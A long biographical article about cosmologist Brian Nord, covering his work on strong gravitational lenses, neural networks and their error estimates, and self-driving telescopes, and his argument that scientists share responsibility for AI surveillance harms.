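# Brian Nord: astrophysicist, machine-learning researcher and critic of how AI is used

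## Education, cosmology and posts at Fermilab and Chicago

Brian Nord is an American cosmologist and machine-learning researcher. He has spent most of his career at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab), the US Department of Energy's particle physics laboratory in Batavia, Illinois, while also holding appointments at the University of Chicago. He studies dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and increasingly the software cosmologists use to study it. In *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026) let a trained program control a four-metre telescope in Chile for half a night. They cite a 2023 paper Nord co-wrote on self-driving telescopes, his term for instruments that choose their own observations in order to test a hypothesis. Most of them work at Fermilab or Chicago, as Nord has. *Safe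 Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) cites two more papers he co-wrote, on methods that help a model trained on one kind of data, such as simulations, work on another, such as real images. Nord has also argued that scientists who improve an algorithm, including himself, share responsibility for what it does outside science. "If [AI] works better for science, it works better for facial recognition," he said in MIT School of Science's *Understanding our place in the universe*, an undated profile from some time after June 2020.

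### Training

Nord grew up in Wisconsin. According to the MIT profile, his high school physics program was unexceptional and he sometimes struggled to keep up, but the school encouraged students to study topics they chose themselves, and he chose space. He earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Johns Hopkins University in 2003, then a master's and a doctorate from the University of Michigan. *Brian Nord*, an entry in the hiddenfigs online directory of scientists, dates the doctorate to 2010.

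The Michigan research concerned galaxy clusters and simulated sky surveys. A sky survey systematically records large parts of the sky. To simulate one, a cosmologist computes an artificial universe with chosen properties and works out what a telescope would record of it. The cosmologist can then check whether a method of analysis recovers those properties, which nobody can do with the real sky.

Nord stayed at Michigan for a postdoctoral fellowship and moved to Fermilab in 2012. In February 2013, Fermilab's online staff list described him as a Research Associate, the laboratory's postdoctoral grade.

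### What clusters and lenses measure

Much of the effort to understand dark energy goes into measuring one number, w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (Jarugula, Nord and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula in which w appears. Light from a distant galaxy stretches on its way to us. If the galaxy's redshift is z, the light's wavelength has grown by a factor of 1 + z, and so have distances in the universe since the light left. Matter was (1 + z)³ times denser at that time than it is now, because the same matter filled a smaller volume. For dark energy, the factor is (1 + z) raised to the power 3(1 + w). If w is exactly −1, as the standard model of cosmology assumes, the power is zero and the density never changes. If w were −0.8, dark energy would have been about one and a half times as dense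 at redshift 1 as it is today. The universe would then have expanded at a different pace, and an object of given redshift would lie at a different distance from us, which is why cosmologists try to measure distances.

One way to study dark energy is to count galaxy clusters, which are groups of hundreds or thousands of galaxies held together by gravity. Clusters take billions of years to assemble, and dark energy slows the process. By counting clusters by mass and distance, cosmologists can estimate how quickly matter gathered and therefore how strongly dark energy opposed it. A cluster's mass is hard to measure because most of it is dark matter, which gives off no light.

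Strong gravitational lenses help with this. A strong lens is a massive object, such as a galaxy or a cluster, whose gravity visibly bends the light of an object behind it into arcs or several images. The bending depends on the total mass and how it is spread out, whether or not the mass shines. When the alignment is nearly perfect the arcs lie on a ring, and the ring's angular size, the Einstein radius, carries the information about distance. For a typical elliptical galaxy acting as the lens, Jarugula and colleagues use

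Einstein radius = 4π × (σ/c)² × (D_ls / D_s)

where σ measures the spread in speed of the stars in the lens galaxy, c is the speed of light, D_ls is the distance from the lens to the source behind it, and D_s is the distance from us to the source. One of their illustrations has a lens with σ of 275 kilometres per second and a source at redshift 2. If the lens is at redshift 0.8, the formula gives a radius of about one arcsecond in the standard model, with matter making up 30% of the universe's contents.

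Changing w from −1 to −0.8 in the same formula shrinks that radius by less than half a percent. The radius is proportional to the square of σ, so an error of a quarter of a percent in the stars' speeds would hide the difference. Many combinations of w and the density of matter also give the same radius, so a single lens cannot determine both, however well it is measured. A lens at another redshift allows a different set of combinations, and the true values must lie where the two sets overlap. More lenses narrow the overlap and average out the errors, so cosmologists want thousands of them.

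Some clusters bend the light from two sources at different distances and so have two Einstein radii. The ratio of these radii depends only weakly on how the cluster's mass is distributed and not at all on the universe's present rate of expansion, so much of the uncertainty about the lens cancels out.

### The surveys, and six lenses found by eye

The Dark Energy Survey photographed the sky to collect objects of this kind. According to Hur and colleagues, who used its records to train their program, the survey used the Blanco telescope in Chile for 758 nights over six years and covered about 5,000 square degrees, roughly an eighth of the sky. The telescope photographed each of some 1,700 fields about ten times through each of five coloured filters. Astronomers can measure a galaxy's position, shape and brightness from the pictures, and estimate its redshift from its colours.

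That estimate is coarse. A spectrograph, which spreads light out by wavelength, is far more precise. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, on a four-metre telescope in Arizona, takes spectra of thousands of galaxies at a time and measures their redshifts precisely enough to turn a flat map of the sky into a three-dimensional one. It can also supply the redshifts and stellar speeds that the lens formula needs. Nord co-wrote SPOKES (2016), a program that simulates a spectroscopic survey from end to end.

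His clearest contribution to the Dark Energy Survey is a search for gravitational lenses. In *Observation and Confirmation of Six Strong Lensing Systems*, Nord, Buckley-Geer and colleagues (2015) examined about 250 square degrees of images from a trial season (November 1, 2012 to February 23, 2013). About 20 people inspected every image by eye for arcs, rings and repeated images, typically blue ones beside red galaxies, and picked out roughly 1,000 objects. A separate search around 67 known clusters added nine candidates, and another around 374 added 39. A smaller group of experienced inspectors ranked all the candidates and kept 53.

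An arc in a picture is only a candidate, since a stretched galaxy in the foreground can look much the same. To settle the matter the team needed spectra showing that the arc lies behind the supposed lens. One system, DES J0250-0008, shows how this works. The colours of its central galaxy put the lens at redshift 0.841, give or take 0.042. The spectrum of one arc had a single strong line at a wavelength of 8,229 ångströms. The team identified it as light that oxygen emits at 3,727, and dividing the first number by the second gives 2.208, hence a redshift of 1.208. The arc is well behind the galaxy. (The error on this redshift is 0.0004, about a hundredth of the error on the one from colours.)

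The team obtained spectra for 21 candidates with two large telescopes in Chile and confirmed six as lenses, three of them new. They were the first lenses on the scale of galaxy groups and clusters confirmed in the survey's data. The spectra ruled out only two of the remaining 15 candidates. The other 13 stayed undecided because nine were too faint to register and four showed light but no usable spectral line. The mass estimates were also rough. For DES J0250-0008, the team estimated 37 trillion times the mass of the sun, with an error of 30 trillion.

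The team's estimate of how many candidates the inspectors missed is more relevant to what Nord did next. Using an earlier survey's results, the team calculated that the trial area should hold about 105 promising candidates, nearly twice as many as they had found, and the full survey about 2,100. They suspected that people scanning large images overlook things. Some regions had been scanned only once, and the team had not measured how reliable each inspector was. They had decided against automated finders because the area was small and a person would have to check the output anyway. This was sensible for 250 square degrees but much less so for the full survey's 5,000, and the surveys that follow should yield on the order of 100,000 lenses.

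Members of the collaboration later confirmed nine systems in the first full year of data, in *Observation and Confirmation of Nine Strong Lensing Systems in Dark Energy Survey* (2019). Nord also worked on the quality of the survey's images. The bibliography entry *Brian Nord* lists a 2016 paper on crowdsourcing image quality checks and a 2021 paper on using machine learning to find stray light. By then, according to Fermilab (2021), he had come to see AI as a way to shorten the visual inspection needed to find lenses.

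### Neural networks and training data

He turned to the neural network, a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers that its makers set by fitting it to examples. A network can be given the 20 inspectors' task of deciding whether a picture contains a lens. A small picture, 32 pixels by 32, is a list of 1,024 brightness values. The network multiplies each value by one of its adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. It repeats this many times with different adjustable numbers, then processes the outputs the same way in a second layer, and perhaps many more. The final output is a single number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the network's score for "lens".

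The adjustable numbers start out random, so the network's first scores are meaningless. A programmer supplies a picture already labelled as a lens, and the network returns, say, 0.3 where the right answer is 1. A training program works out which way to change each adjustable number to raise the score slightly, changes them all, and moves on to the next picture. After enough pictures, lenses tend to score high and ordinary galaxies low. Nobody writes down what an arc looks like, so the network learns about arcs only from the labelled pictures, which are called the training data. The programmer then tests the network on labelled pictures that were not used in training, because good results on the old ones might only show that it had memorised them.

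Finding enough examples of lenses is difficult. When Nord and colleagues surveyed the field in 2015, all previous searches together had produced on the order of 1,000 lenses and candidates. Jarugula and colleagues trained a network for the harder job of measuring w and the density of matter, using 1,990,000 images, all of them simulated. This is the Michigan method again, but the artificial sky is now used to build the analysis tool as well as to check it. The obvious weakness is that the lens galaxy's own light is removed perfectly from the simulated images, as it never quite is from real ones, so the network cannot learn from them how to handle the light that remains.

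### Posts, with dates

After the research associateship, the following posts have a date or can be placed approximately:

- **July 2019.** Fermilab (2019) described Nord simply as a Fermilab scientist when it announced a University of Chicago grant to him.
- **July 2021.** Fermilab placed him in its AI Project Office and its Cosmic Frontier Center. At Chicago he was a CASE scientist in the Department of Astronomy and Astrophysics (the letters stand for the Consortium for Advanced Science and Engineering, which links the university with the national laboratories) and a senior member of the Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics. He also directed the Deep Skies Lab, a research group he had co-founded.
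- **After June 2020.** He was a Martin Luther King Jr. Visiting Scholar at MIT, in the Laboratory for Nuclear Science, with the physicist Jesse Thaler as host. The MIT profile confirms the post without giving the year.
- **June 2025.** Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, give three affiliations for Nord: Fermilab, the Chicago astronomy department and the Kavli Institute.
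- **September 2025.** Cuevas-Zepeda, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Sensor Characterization with Bayesian Optimization*, give the same three.
- **August 2026.** Jarugula and colleagues list him under Fermilab's Scientific Computing Division.

Several undated pages give other titles. University of Chicago's *Brian Nord* lists him as an associate scientist in Fermilab's Machine Intelligence Group and co-leader of education and public engagement at the Kavli Institute. Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Brian Nord* lists the same group but gives his Chicago title as Visiting Research Assistant Professor, as does University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists reflect on need to address racism, inequality*. The University of Chicago astronomy department's page lists him as a "CASE Associate". The visiting title is probably older, because the article that uses it concerns the #ShutDownSTEM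 protest of June 2020, whereas Fermilab was using a CASE title by July 2021 and the department page carries news from May 2021. Fermilab's *AI People* still lists Nord on the AI project team. Its footer mentions the contractor that took over the laboratory in January 2025, but the footer may have been updated without the list.

The 2025 papers are therefore the best evidence for the three affiliations together, and the August 2026 paper is the newest evidence for Fermilab. Neither is conclusive about where Nord works in December 2026, because scientists usually list the institution where they did the work. Two of the August paper's four authors had already left when it appeared, one for Google DeepMind and the other for independent research.

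## Machine learning in cosmology: what Nord built and what it can be trusted to do

About 20 people searched by eye for the lenses that Nord and his colleagues reported in 2015, two years after he took up strong lensing at Fermilab. In January 2021 he told Astrobites' *Meet the AAS Keynote Speakers* that having to scan tens of thousands of images by hand "made me sad", and that he then started thinking about deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. He probably made the change in 2015 or 2016. In an April 2021 talk at Harvard's Institute for Theory and Computation, he dated the current era of the field to those years. In *Distortion*, an undated first-person piece in University of Chicago Magazine, he put the first searches for lenses with neural networks in 2016.

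Nord wrote in the magazine that people still double-check what a network picks out, and that a search by hand is sometimes faster because the network takes so much preparation. His group trains the networks on simulated lenses because few real ones are known. A simulation needs only a background galaxy, a mass in front of it, the equations for the light's path, and the telescope's noise. According to Nord, the results can fool astronomers who have looked at real lenses for decades.

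Much of this work came out of the Deep Skies Lab, which began as a journal club for discussing new papers. Nord founded it with Camille Avestruz, then a postdoctoral researcher at Chicago, and Joshua Peek of the Space Telescope Science Institute. They wanted astronomers and AI specialists to work on the same problems, publish their code and credit each other properly. The lab is more a network of collaborators than a physical laboratory. Its software page lists 2017 as the lab's starting year, Nord as its leader and 24 collections of code, including a program for simulating lenses. Aleksandra Ćiprijanović, who led the lab's work on merging galaxies, co-authored most of the later papers.

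### Finding objects and measuring them

At Harvard, Nord said that even if everyone stopped improving deep learning algorithms that day, astronomers could still use them to find more of the kinds of object they already know, and faster than before. He was much less confident about using them to measure things from images.

When a network wrongly marks a galaxy as a lens, somebody looks at the picture or takes a spectrum and rejects the candidate, but no similar check catches a wrong measurement. An Einstein radius changes so little with w that a measurement of it is useless for studying dark energy unless the physicist knows how large the error may be. In the Astrobites interview, Nord complained that deep learning does not readily supply error estimates a physicist can interpret.

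Nord cited three results from his group to show how well networks find objects: a 10% improvement for merging galaxies, 20% from domain adaptation and 26% for galaxy clusters. The papers support these figures, though the first two are gains in percentage points and the third is a relative gain.

The merger result comes from *DeepMerge* (Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues, 2020). The team took 8,930 simulated images of galaxies at redshift 2 and trained a small network to identify which were merging. On clean images, its purity (the share of its detections that were real mergers) was 0.81 and its completeness (the share of real mergers it found) was 0.80. An earlier method, which combined many simple decision trees, had scored about 0.7 on both. On images with noise like that of the Hubble Space Telescope, the network's purity fell to 0.77 and its completeness to 0.78. When the team reshuffled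 which images went into training, purity on clean images ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The published figure is the top of that range, so some of the network's lead over the earlier method may be luck.

A more worrying result in the same paper is that the network trained on clean images found 3% of the mergers when the team tested it on the noisy ones. The noise was the only difference, since the galaxies were of the same kind and came from the same simulation.

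Domain adaptation is meant to repair this. In Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMerge II*, the harder test was to train on simulated nearby galaxies and then classify real ones from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. An ordinary network got 92% of the simulated images right and 50% of the real ones, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. Before a network gives a score, it turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. The team trained the network to get the scores right and at the same time to keep this quantity small:

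D = S(sim, sim) + S(real, real) − 2 × S(sim, real)

S is the average similarity between the features of two pictures. The similarity is high if the features nearly match and close to zero if they differ a lot. If simulated and real pictures have the same distribution of features, the three averages are equal and D is zero. The method is attractive because calculating D doesn't require labels for the real pictures.

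On its own this raised accuracy on real images only from 50% to 53%. It reached 69% when the team also started from a network already trained on simulated distant mergers. In his talk, Nord credited the gain to a different technique, adversarial domain adaptation, in which one part of the network learns to distinguish simulated features from real ones while the rest learns to make them indistinguishable. That technique worked between two sets of simulated images but failed on the real ones. Adaptation therefore closed 19 points of the 46-point gap between a network trained only on simulations and one trained directly on labelled real images, which scored 96%. It also lowered accuracy on the simulated images by 9 points.

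*DeepSZ* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a neural network for finding galaxy clusters in simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. A cluster's hot gas leaves a faint dip in these maps, and the standard method searches for dips of the expected shape. That method had a purity and a completeness of 0.61, and the network did no better, with 0.59 and 0.61. But the two found different clusters, and combining their scores raised completeness to 0.77. Purity was 0.60, so four in ten detections were still false. The simulated maps also left out the telescope's blur.

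The cluster case also shows that Nord's distinction is less clear than it sounds. Cosmologists who count clusters to study dark energy have to know what share of them the search missed, because any error in that share directly affects the measurement.

### The pendulum test

By 2020 astronomers were publishing deep-learning measurements with error bars, and Nord doubted that the bars meant anything. Nobody could check, because nobody knows the right error bar for a galaxy. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, therefore used a pendulum, for which a first-year student can work it out. A pendulum of length L that takes a time T to swing back and forth gives the strength of gravity, g:

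g = 4π² × L / T²

A 1% error in L makes g wrong by 1%. A 1% error in T makes it wrong by about 2%, because T is squared. If the two errors are independent, the experimenter squares them, adds them and takes the square root. With 2% in length and 3% in period, the error in g is

√(0.02² + 0.06²) = 0.063, or 6.3%.

A result of 9.8 metres per second squared would then be uncertain by about 0.6. (This takes 3% as the error in the period finally used. If each single reading is off by 3% and the experimenter averages ten, the period error falls to 3%/√10 and the error in g to 2.8%.)

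Caldeira and Nord simulated 90,000 pendulums for training, with g between 5 and 15 and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. The network received 13 numbers for each pendulum: the mass, the angle of swing, the length and ten readings of the period. The formula for g doesn't use the mass or the angle, but a student would record them. The length always had 2% noise. The noise in the period varied from one pendulum to the next, so the correct error bar varied too.

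A network's answer has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model itself, which may be unreliable where it had few examples, and it shrinks as examples are added. To estimate both, Caldeira and Nord obtained ten versions of each network, each giving a value for g and an error due to noise. They took the root mean square of the ten errors as the noise part and the spread of the ten values as the model part, then combined the two by squares as before. The model part is small if all ten values are close to 9.8 and large if they scatter between 7 and 13, which is a sign to the user that the answer may be unreliable.

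They compared three ways of getting the ten versions. A deep ensemble is the same network trained ten times from different random starting numbers. A Bayesian neural network replaces each adjustable number with a range of likely values, and each version is drawn from those ranges. Concrete dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it runs, and sets the proportion during training.

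| Method | Match with the right error, period noise 1–5% | Period noise 1–10% | Period noise 1–20% | Miscalibration, lengths as in training | Miscalibration, lengths of 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.019 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian network | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.035 | 0.067 |

The match is measured as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. When the noise in training ranged only from 1% to 5%, the networks settled on the average, and all three methods gave every pendulum the same percentage error however noisy its readings were. Deep ensembles and dropout improved once the range reached 10%, but the Bayesian network improved only at 20%. Nord's explanation at Harvard was that training must include a wide variety of uncertainties as well as a wide variety of values.

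This failure is easy to miss because the usual check only counts how often the truth falls inside the error bar. Error bars that are right on average can pass this check even if they are wrong for nearly every individual case. Miscalibration measures the result of the check, from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (the worst possible).

The networks also failed when Caldeira and Nord tested them outside the training range. For pendulums with g above 15, the networks gave answers near 15 and never higher, with error bars far too small to cover the error. For unfamiliar lengths, dropout did worst because its estimates of model uncertainty were close to zero for most inputs. Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks became less certain as the inputs moved further from the training data, perhaps enough to flag an unusual case but not enough to cover the error. Caldeira and Nord recommend ensembles and advise users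 to check that the error estimates vary from case to case.

A pendulum is a very easy problem, and Caldeira and Nord do not claim that their ranking of the methods holds generally. The methods' failures matter more than the ranking. If a network underestimates its uncertainty for a pendulum slightly longer than those it trained on, nobody should trust its results for a lens unlike any in the simulations.

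### Error estimates since 2020

In 2021 the US Department of Energy gave Nord an Early Career Research Award of $2.5 million over five years to work on this problem. According to Fermilab, 83 researchers nationwide received the award that year, including two of its own. Nord planned to build on simulation-based inference, which he described to Fermilab as a sophisticated form of guess-and-check in which researchers simulate the universe under different physical models until the output matches the data. The network is meant to speed up the comparison. His team would first compare existing methods for detecting objects such as lenses in simulated data, then measure properties such as brightness and mass, and eventually produce new measurements of cosmic acceleration from real surveys.

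A follow-up to the pendulum test, *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024), was not encouraging. It used networks to estimate the total brightness of simple artificial pictures of galaxies, 32 pixels by 32. The correct error is again easy to calculate, since independent noise in 1,024 pixels adds up to √1,024, or 32, times the noise in one. The study also used data from a straight line, and tested both kinds of data with three levels of noise on either the input or the answer, making 12 tests. Deep ensembles gave well-calibrated errors in seven of them. Deep evidential regression, a newer method that takes less computation because it needs only one network, did so in two. Both methods did worst on pictures with noise in the pixels, the case most like astronomy.

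Nord has nonetheless moved on to measurement. *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (Poh, Samudre and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a supervisor, and he co-wrote the paper by Jarugula and colleagues on measuring w. Both papers use simulated lenses, so the methods still have to be tested on real ones. The 2021 merger network lost most of its accuracy when applied to real data instead of simulations. *SIDDA* (Pandya, Patel and Nord, 2025) proposes another method of domain adaptation, for classifying images.

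Other groups are also trying to close this gap. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky* (2025) is about finding lenses in images from Europe's Euclid space telescope. The team added real lenses to the training data and left adversarial domain adaptation for possible later work. It had only 110 real lenses to test on, and the score depended more on which lenses were in the test set than on the network's random initialization. *HaloFlow II* (2026) uses domain adaptation to estimate the masses of the dark matter halos around galaxies, and cites a paper by Nord's group.

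Nord said at Harvard that astronomers needed shared benchmark data to compare methods on the same terms. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) is a competition roughly along those lines, about uncertainties and mismatched data in cosmology. The need for a contest shows that researchers had not settled either problem by April 2026.

### Toward a self-driving telescope

Nord's work on automation goes back to *SPOKES*, the survey simulator. Nord, Amara and colleagues (2016) designed it to simulate a whole spectroscopic survey at once because the survey's parts depend on each other. Astronomers must choose the target galaxies before the survey starts. Each type of target needs optical fibres leading to a spectrograph for the right wavelengths, so a poor choice of targets can leave fibres unused and distort the final map. SPOKES begins with an artificial universe, selects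 targets, assigns fibres, measures redshifts and calculates what the survey would reveal about dark energy. It can then change the settings and run again to optimise a chosen measure.

In 2019 the University of Chicago gave Nord and the computer scientist Yuxin Chen a grant to use AI to design an experiment optimised for measuring the expansion rate of the universe, and to automate the loop of simulation, scheduling and analysis. The grant was one of five in a programme that, according to Fermilab, offered $400,000 in total.

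Nord recalled at Harvard that colleagues had scheduled the Dark Energy Survey by running a slow simulation, meeting repeatedly to look at plots of the coming month, and picking one that looked good. He thought a program could do this by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues (2018) had already designed an automated scheduler for a large survey in *A Framework for Telescope Schedulers*.

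Nord wanted to proceed in stages. The program would first draw up a schedule in advance, then run on a small private telescope, then steer a telescope live. After that it would control the instrument's inner workings, and then choose which simulation or analysis to run next. Later, several telescopes might work together. Nord called the linked version dangerous, because a fault in one part stops the whole loop and the instrument may cost millions or billions of dollars. He therefore wanted guardrails, and wanted machine control proven before anyone added decisions about science. He also expected people to keep setting the goals and the rules on who may use a telescope, at least for now.

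The plan's longest-term goal was a system that forms its own hypotheses. His group had started a proposal for this the week of the talk and planned to try the system on a pendulum first. He also mentioned that a Department of Energy workshop had asked him and others to imagine self-driving facilities 30 years ahead, but he offered no forecast of his own.

The first stage is the subject of Terranova, Nord and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Driving Telescopes*. They trained a network on 309,599 simulated observations from the Stone Edge Observatory. For each patch of sky, the network estimates the reward for pointing there next plus the rewards likely to follow, with each further step counting for 80% of the one before. The telescope goes to the patch with the highest total. The reward was a measure of image quality close to the one that Hur and colleagues use:

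t_eff = η² × (0.9 / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the air, FWHM is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds, b is the brightness of the sky, and b_dark is its brightness on a good dark night. If the air blurs stars to 1.2 arcseconds and everything else is ideal, t_eff is 0.56, so the exposure is as useful as one 56% as long under ideal conditions. The trained network received an average of 87% of the best reward available at each step, compared with 39% for pointing at random. But the simulation had no weather, and image quality was the only goal.

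The live stage came in June 2026 on the Blanco telescope, in work that Nord did not co-author. Hur and colleagues used a program that imitates the schedules of the Dark Energy Survey, rather than reinforcement learning. It could choose only unfinished fields above the horizon. Given a moment from a past night, it picked a spot within five degrees of the real choice 81% of the time. When it followed its own choices through a simulated night, its t_eff was on average 7% worse than the original scheduler's, and about 13% worse toward morning. It tended to make short moves, which probably kept the telescope on the same region as that region sank toward the horizon, where the telescope looks through more air.

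On the real sky, the program took 149 exposures in 5.2 hours, with an average t_eff of 0.75, the same as in a simulated run of that night. The test covered only one half-night, in good weather. Hur and colleagues call it a first for a leading national observatory, though *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) describes a learned scheduler that had already run real observations elsewhere, at the Muztagh station in Xinjiang.

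Telescopes can now follow a learned schedule live, five years after Nord described that stage as still to come. This is self-driving in the sense he used at Harvard, which covered scheduling and machine control. Forming hypotheses is a separate, later step that the Blanco program does not attempt. The program copies choices that an earlier scheduler made for a survey that people had designed. Hur and colleagues plan to train its successor by reinforcement learning, which would let it depart from the old schedules but would require someone to decide what to reward.

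## The argument that scientists share responsibility for AI

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated a program that judges in several US states could consult when deciding how long to jail someone, and found it biased against Black people. The program's code was secret and no public body oversaw it. Nord told Gizmodo, in an undated interview from about 2020 or 2021, that ProPublica's article first made him see AI as harmful. Over several years he had grown excited about neural networks, and now he saw that courts were already using software that could harm him as a Black man.

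Nord did not want to start from scratch, so he looked for people who were already working on the problem. They included Black in AI, a network of Black researchers in the field, and Joy Buolamwini, who had helped found the Algorithmic Justice League. The physicist Savannah Thais made much the same case as Nord in *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now* (2020), writing that physicists cannot disown the wider effects of their algorithms just because they built them for physics.

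### From galaxies to faces

Nord's argument starts from the fact that image recognition is a general method. If a programmer replaces a network's labelled pictures of gravitational lenses with labelled photographs of people, the same program will learn faces. Someone who makes the method better at recognizing galaxies may also make it better at recognizing faces, because anyone can read the paper and copy the idea. Nord concludes that scientists who contribute to the method have a duty to think about how people will use it and to take some action.

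Nord has expressed varying confidence that scientists' work on AI also advances its use outside science. In a 2019 white paper, he and his co-authors wrote only that people who advance these algorithms "may be contributing" to changes outside their field. In January 2021, he raised the idea with Astrobites as a question, asking how much his work on galaxies also helped facial recognition. By May 2024, in Symmetry's *A physicists' guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence*, he thought it "highly likely" that tools he improved for science would also work better elsewhere, and said, "I'm essentially building technologies to surveil myself."

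This is also the step that most needs evidence. A network trained on galaxies is useless for faces, so only the training method can carry over. Some of Nord's own research is on methods that could transfer. A police force that trains a program on passport photographs and then runs it on street cameras has the same problem as an astronomer who trains a program on simulations and then applies it to real observations, and domain adaptation might help both. But astronomers have mostly borrowed these ideas from machine learning. Machine-learning researchers invented the adversarial domain adaptation, deep ensembles and concrete dropout that Nord's group tested. Nord did not name an improvement from astronomy that had ended up in a facial recognition product, either at Harvard or in the interviews with Gizmodo, Astrobites and Symmetry.

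Fermilab, Nord's employer, has drawn a more reassuring conclusion from a similar premise. In a 2019 response on the US government's plan for AI research, it argued that investment in scientific AI is particularly valuable because science and society both need accurate, transparent and accountable algorithms. If improvements carry over from science to society, the beneficial ones should do so as well as the dangerous ones.

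### The harms Nord has in mind

Nord gave most of his examples in the April 2021 talk at Harvard ITC. He said Google had collected people's data for decades in return for services such as free email, before they understood what the data was worth. Amazon sold glasses, earbuds and rings with microphones. Clearview AI had copied photographs from social media, against the sites' terms of service, so that police could match a suspect's picture to a name. Facial recognition was in use in schools, in airports and on British pavements. One standard set of training pictures showed mostly men and mostly light-skinned people. Several people had gone to jail because of faulty matches. He was harshest about computer scientists who claim to predict a person's gender, sexuality or politics, which he called unethical and technically unsound.

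His example from academic life was a neural network meant to speed up the selection of doctoral students. Its makers trained it on past applications, each labelled with the faculty's decision to accept or reject. Such a network scores well when it agrees with the faculty, so if they had turned down good applicants from some group, it would have to do the same. Testing it on applications held back from training would not expose the problem, because those are labelled with the same faculty's decisions. Nord told Gizmodo that the problem should have been obvious to anyone developing the algorithm. He said in the Harvard talk that, thankfully, its users had dropped it.

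The sentencing program and the admissions network are good evidence that institutions adopt such tools without enough oversight. Neither has to recognise anything in a picture, though, so they do little to support the claim about galaxies and faces.

False matches in facial recognition happen because the program works badly, so a better method, or training pictures that include more kinds of people, would make them rarer. But improving the program also makes surveillance worse. If a physicist's improvement does reach the police, it may spare some innocent people from arrest while making everybody easier to track. Nord's argument therefore depends much more on surveillance than on bias, though he often discusses the two together.

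Surveillance fits the fear that Nord described to Gizmodo as his biggest, that people with access to technology will use it to subjugate those who are already oppressed. He credited the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri with advancing this view. He told Astrobites that with any technology this disruptive, one should ask how people will use it "to concentrate power" and how they might use it to distribute power more evenly. He thought there was still time to distribute power more evenly, but that it was running short.

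At Harvard, Nord said that humans still controlled the machines and were quite capable of doing harm with them, so he was not worried about "robot overlords", or at least not yet. He was concerned about weapons, and the abstract of his 2020 LSST keynote, *From disruption, opportunity*, lists automated weaponry alongside surveillance and facial recognition. At Harvard he also recommended the newly released final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a sign that much more autonomous weapons might be coming soon.

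### Bans, agencies and safety rules

At Harvard, Nord objected to what he called a "doctrine of inevitability", the attitude that people must keep using a technology because it exists. As evidence against it, he said at least 13 cities had banned facial recognition in municipal systems, including their police forces, after residents formed coalitions and campaigned for bans. The count dates from 2021, and such bans can be undone, as in New Orleans, where the city council banned police use in December 2020 and in July 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. Nord had told Gizmodo that a few cities would not be enough without a broader coalition.

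The bans show that a society can refuse a particular use of a method, but not that it can refuse the method itself, since a city that forbids its police to use facial recognition doesn't stop anyone from improving image recognition. This suggests that councils and legislatures have more control over the outcome than the scientists who write the algorithms, and most of Nord's remedies target public institutions.

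Nord's main proposal is algorithmic accountability, meaning public oversight of algorithms and of the people who build and use them. He suggested to Gizmodo that local, national and institutional agencies could provide this oversight. They would ask questions at the start of a project instead of afterwards, while still allowing the science to proceed. Separate policies would set how safe an algorithm must be before anyone uses it on humans or other living things. He wanted a very diverse group of people to design the agencies and the policies, and suggested that developers might have to study these issues before releasing their work.

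Nord took workplace safety as his model. He said that a laboratory makes its staff go through a checklist before they take out a ladder, and asked why AI had nothing similar. The comparison is useful but incomplete. A ladder mostly endangers the person on it, and the employer can see the accident, while a published algorithm may harm strangers years later in a use that no checklist foresaw. Nord admitted that nobody can predict every use. He did not say whether his agencies could block a project or only question it, or what level of safety would be enough.

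An exchange at Harvard shows why Nord did not expect competition between companies to solve the problem. Nelson Caldwell, an audience member, imagined baseball umpired by two rival programs, one from Apple and one from Google. People could argue over the programs' disagreements, as courts do with expert witnesses. Nord thought having several systems made sense, but wondered who would decide between them. He worried that people would prefer one company to run everything because that would spare them a hard argument about their rights. He thought this might happen without regulation and a better-informed public.

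Nord saw his technical job as making algorithms as interpretable as possible, so that scientists could tell regulators what they knew about a model and how to use it. Rebecca Nevin, who later led the DeepUQ study of error estimates with him, objected that an interpretable model is not automatically an ethical one, and Nord agreed completely. Someone could use a facial recognition program to follow protesters home even if the reason for each match were clear, so people have to decide separately whether to use it.

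He wanted physicists to work with social scientists and ethicists on decisions of that kind. He told the Harvard audience that he lacked the training to make them himself, and that physicists tended to believe they could be experts in everything. He was reading scholars of race and technology such as Ruha Benjamin, and hoped to work with them. A workshop at the University of Chicago and some early discussions at Fermilab had already taken place, but he told Gizmodo that the field did not yet have the critical mass to develop policy.

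### The 2019 white paper

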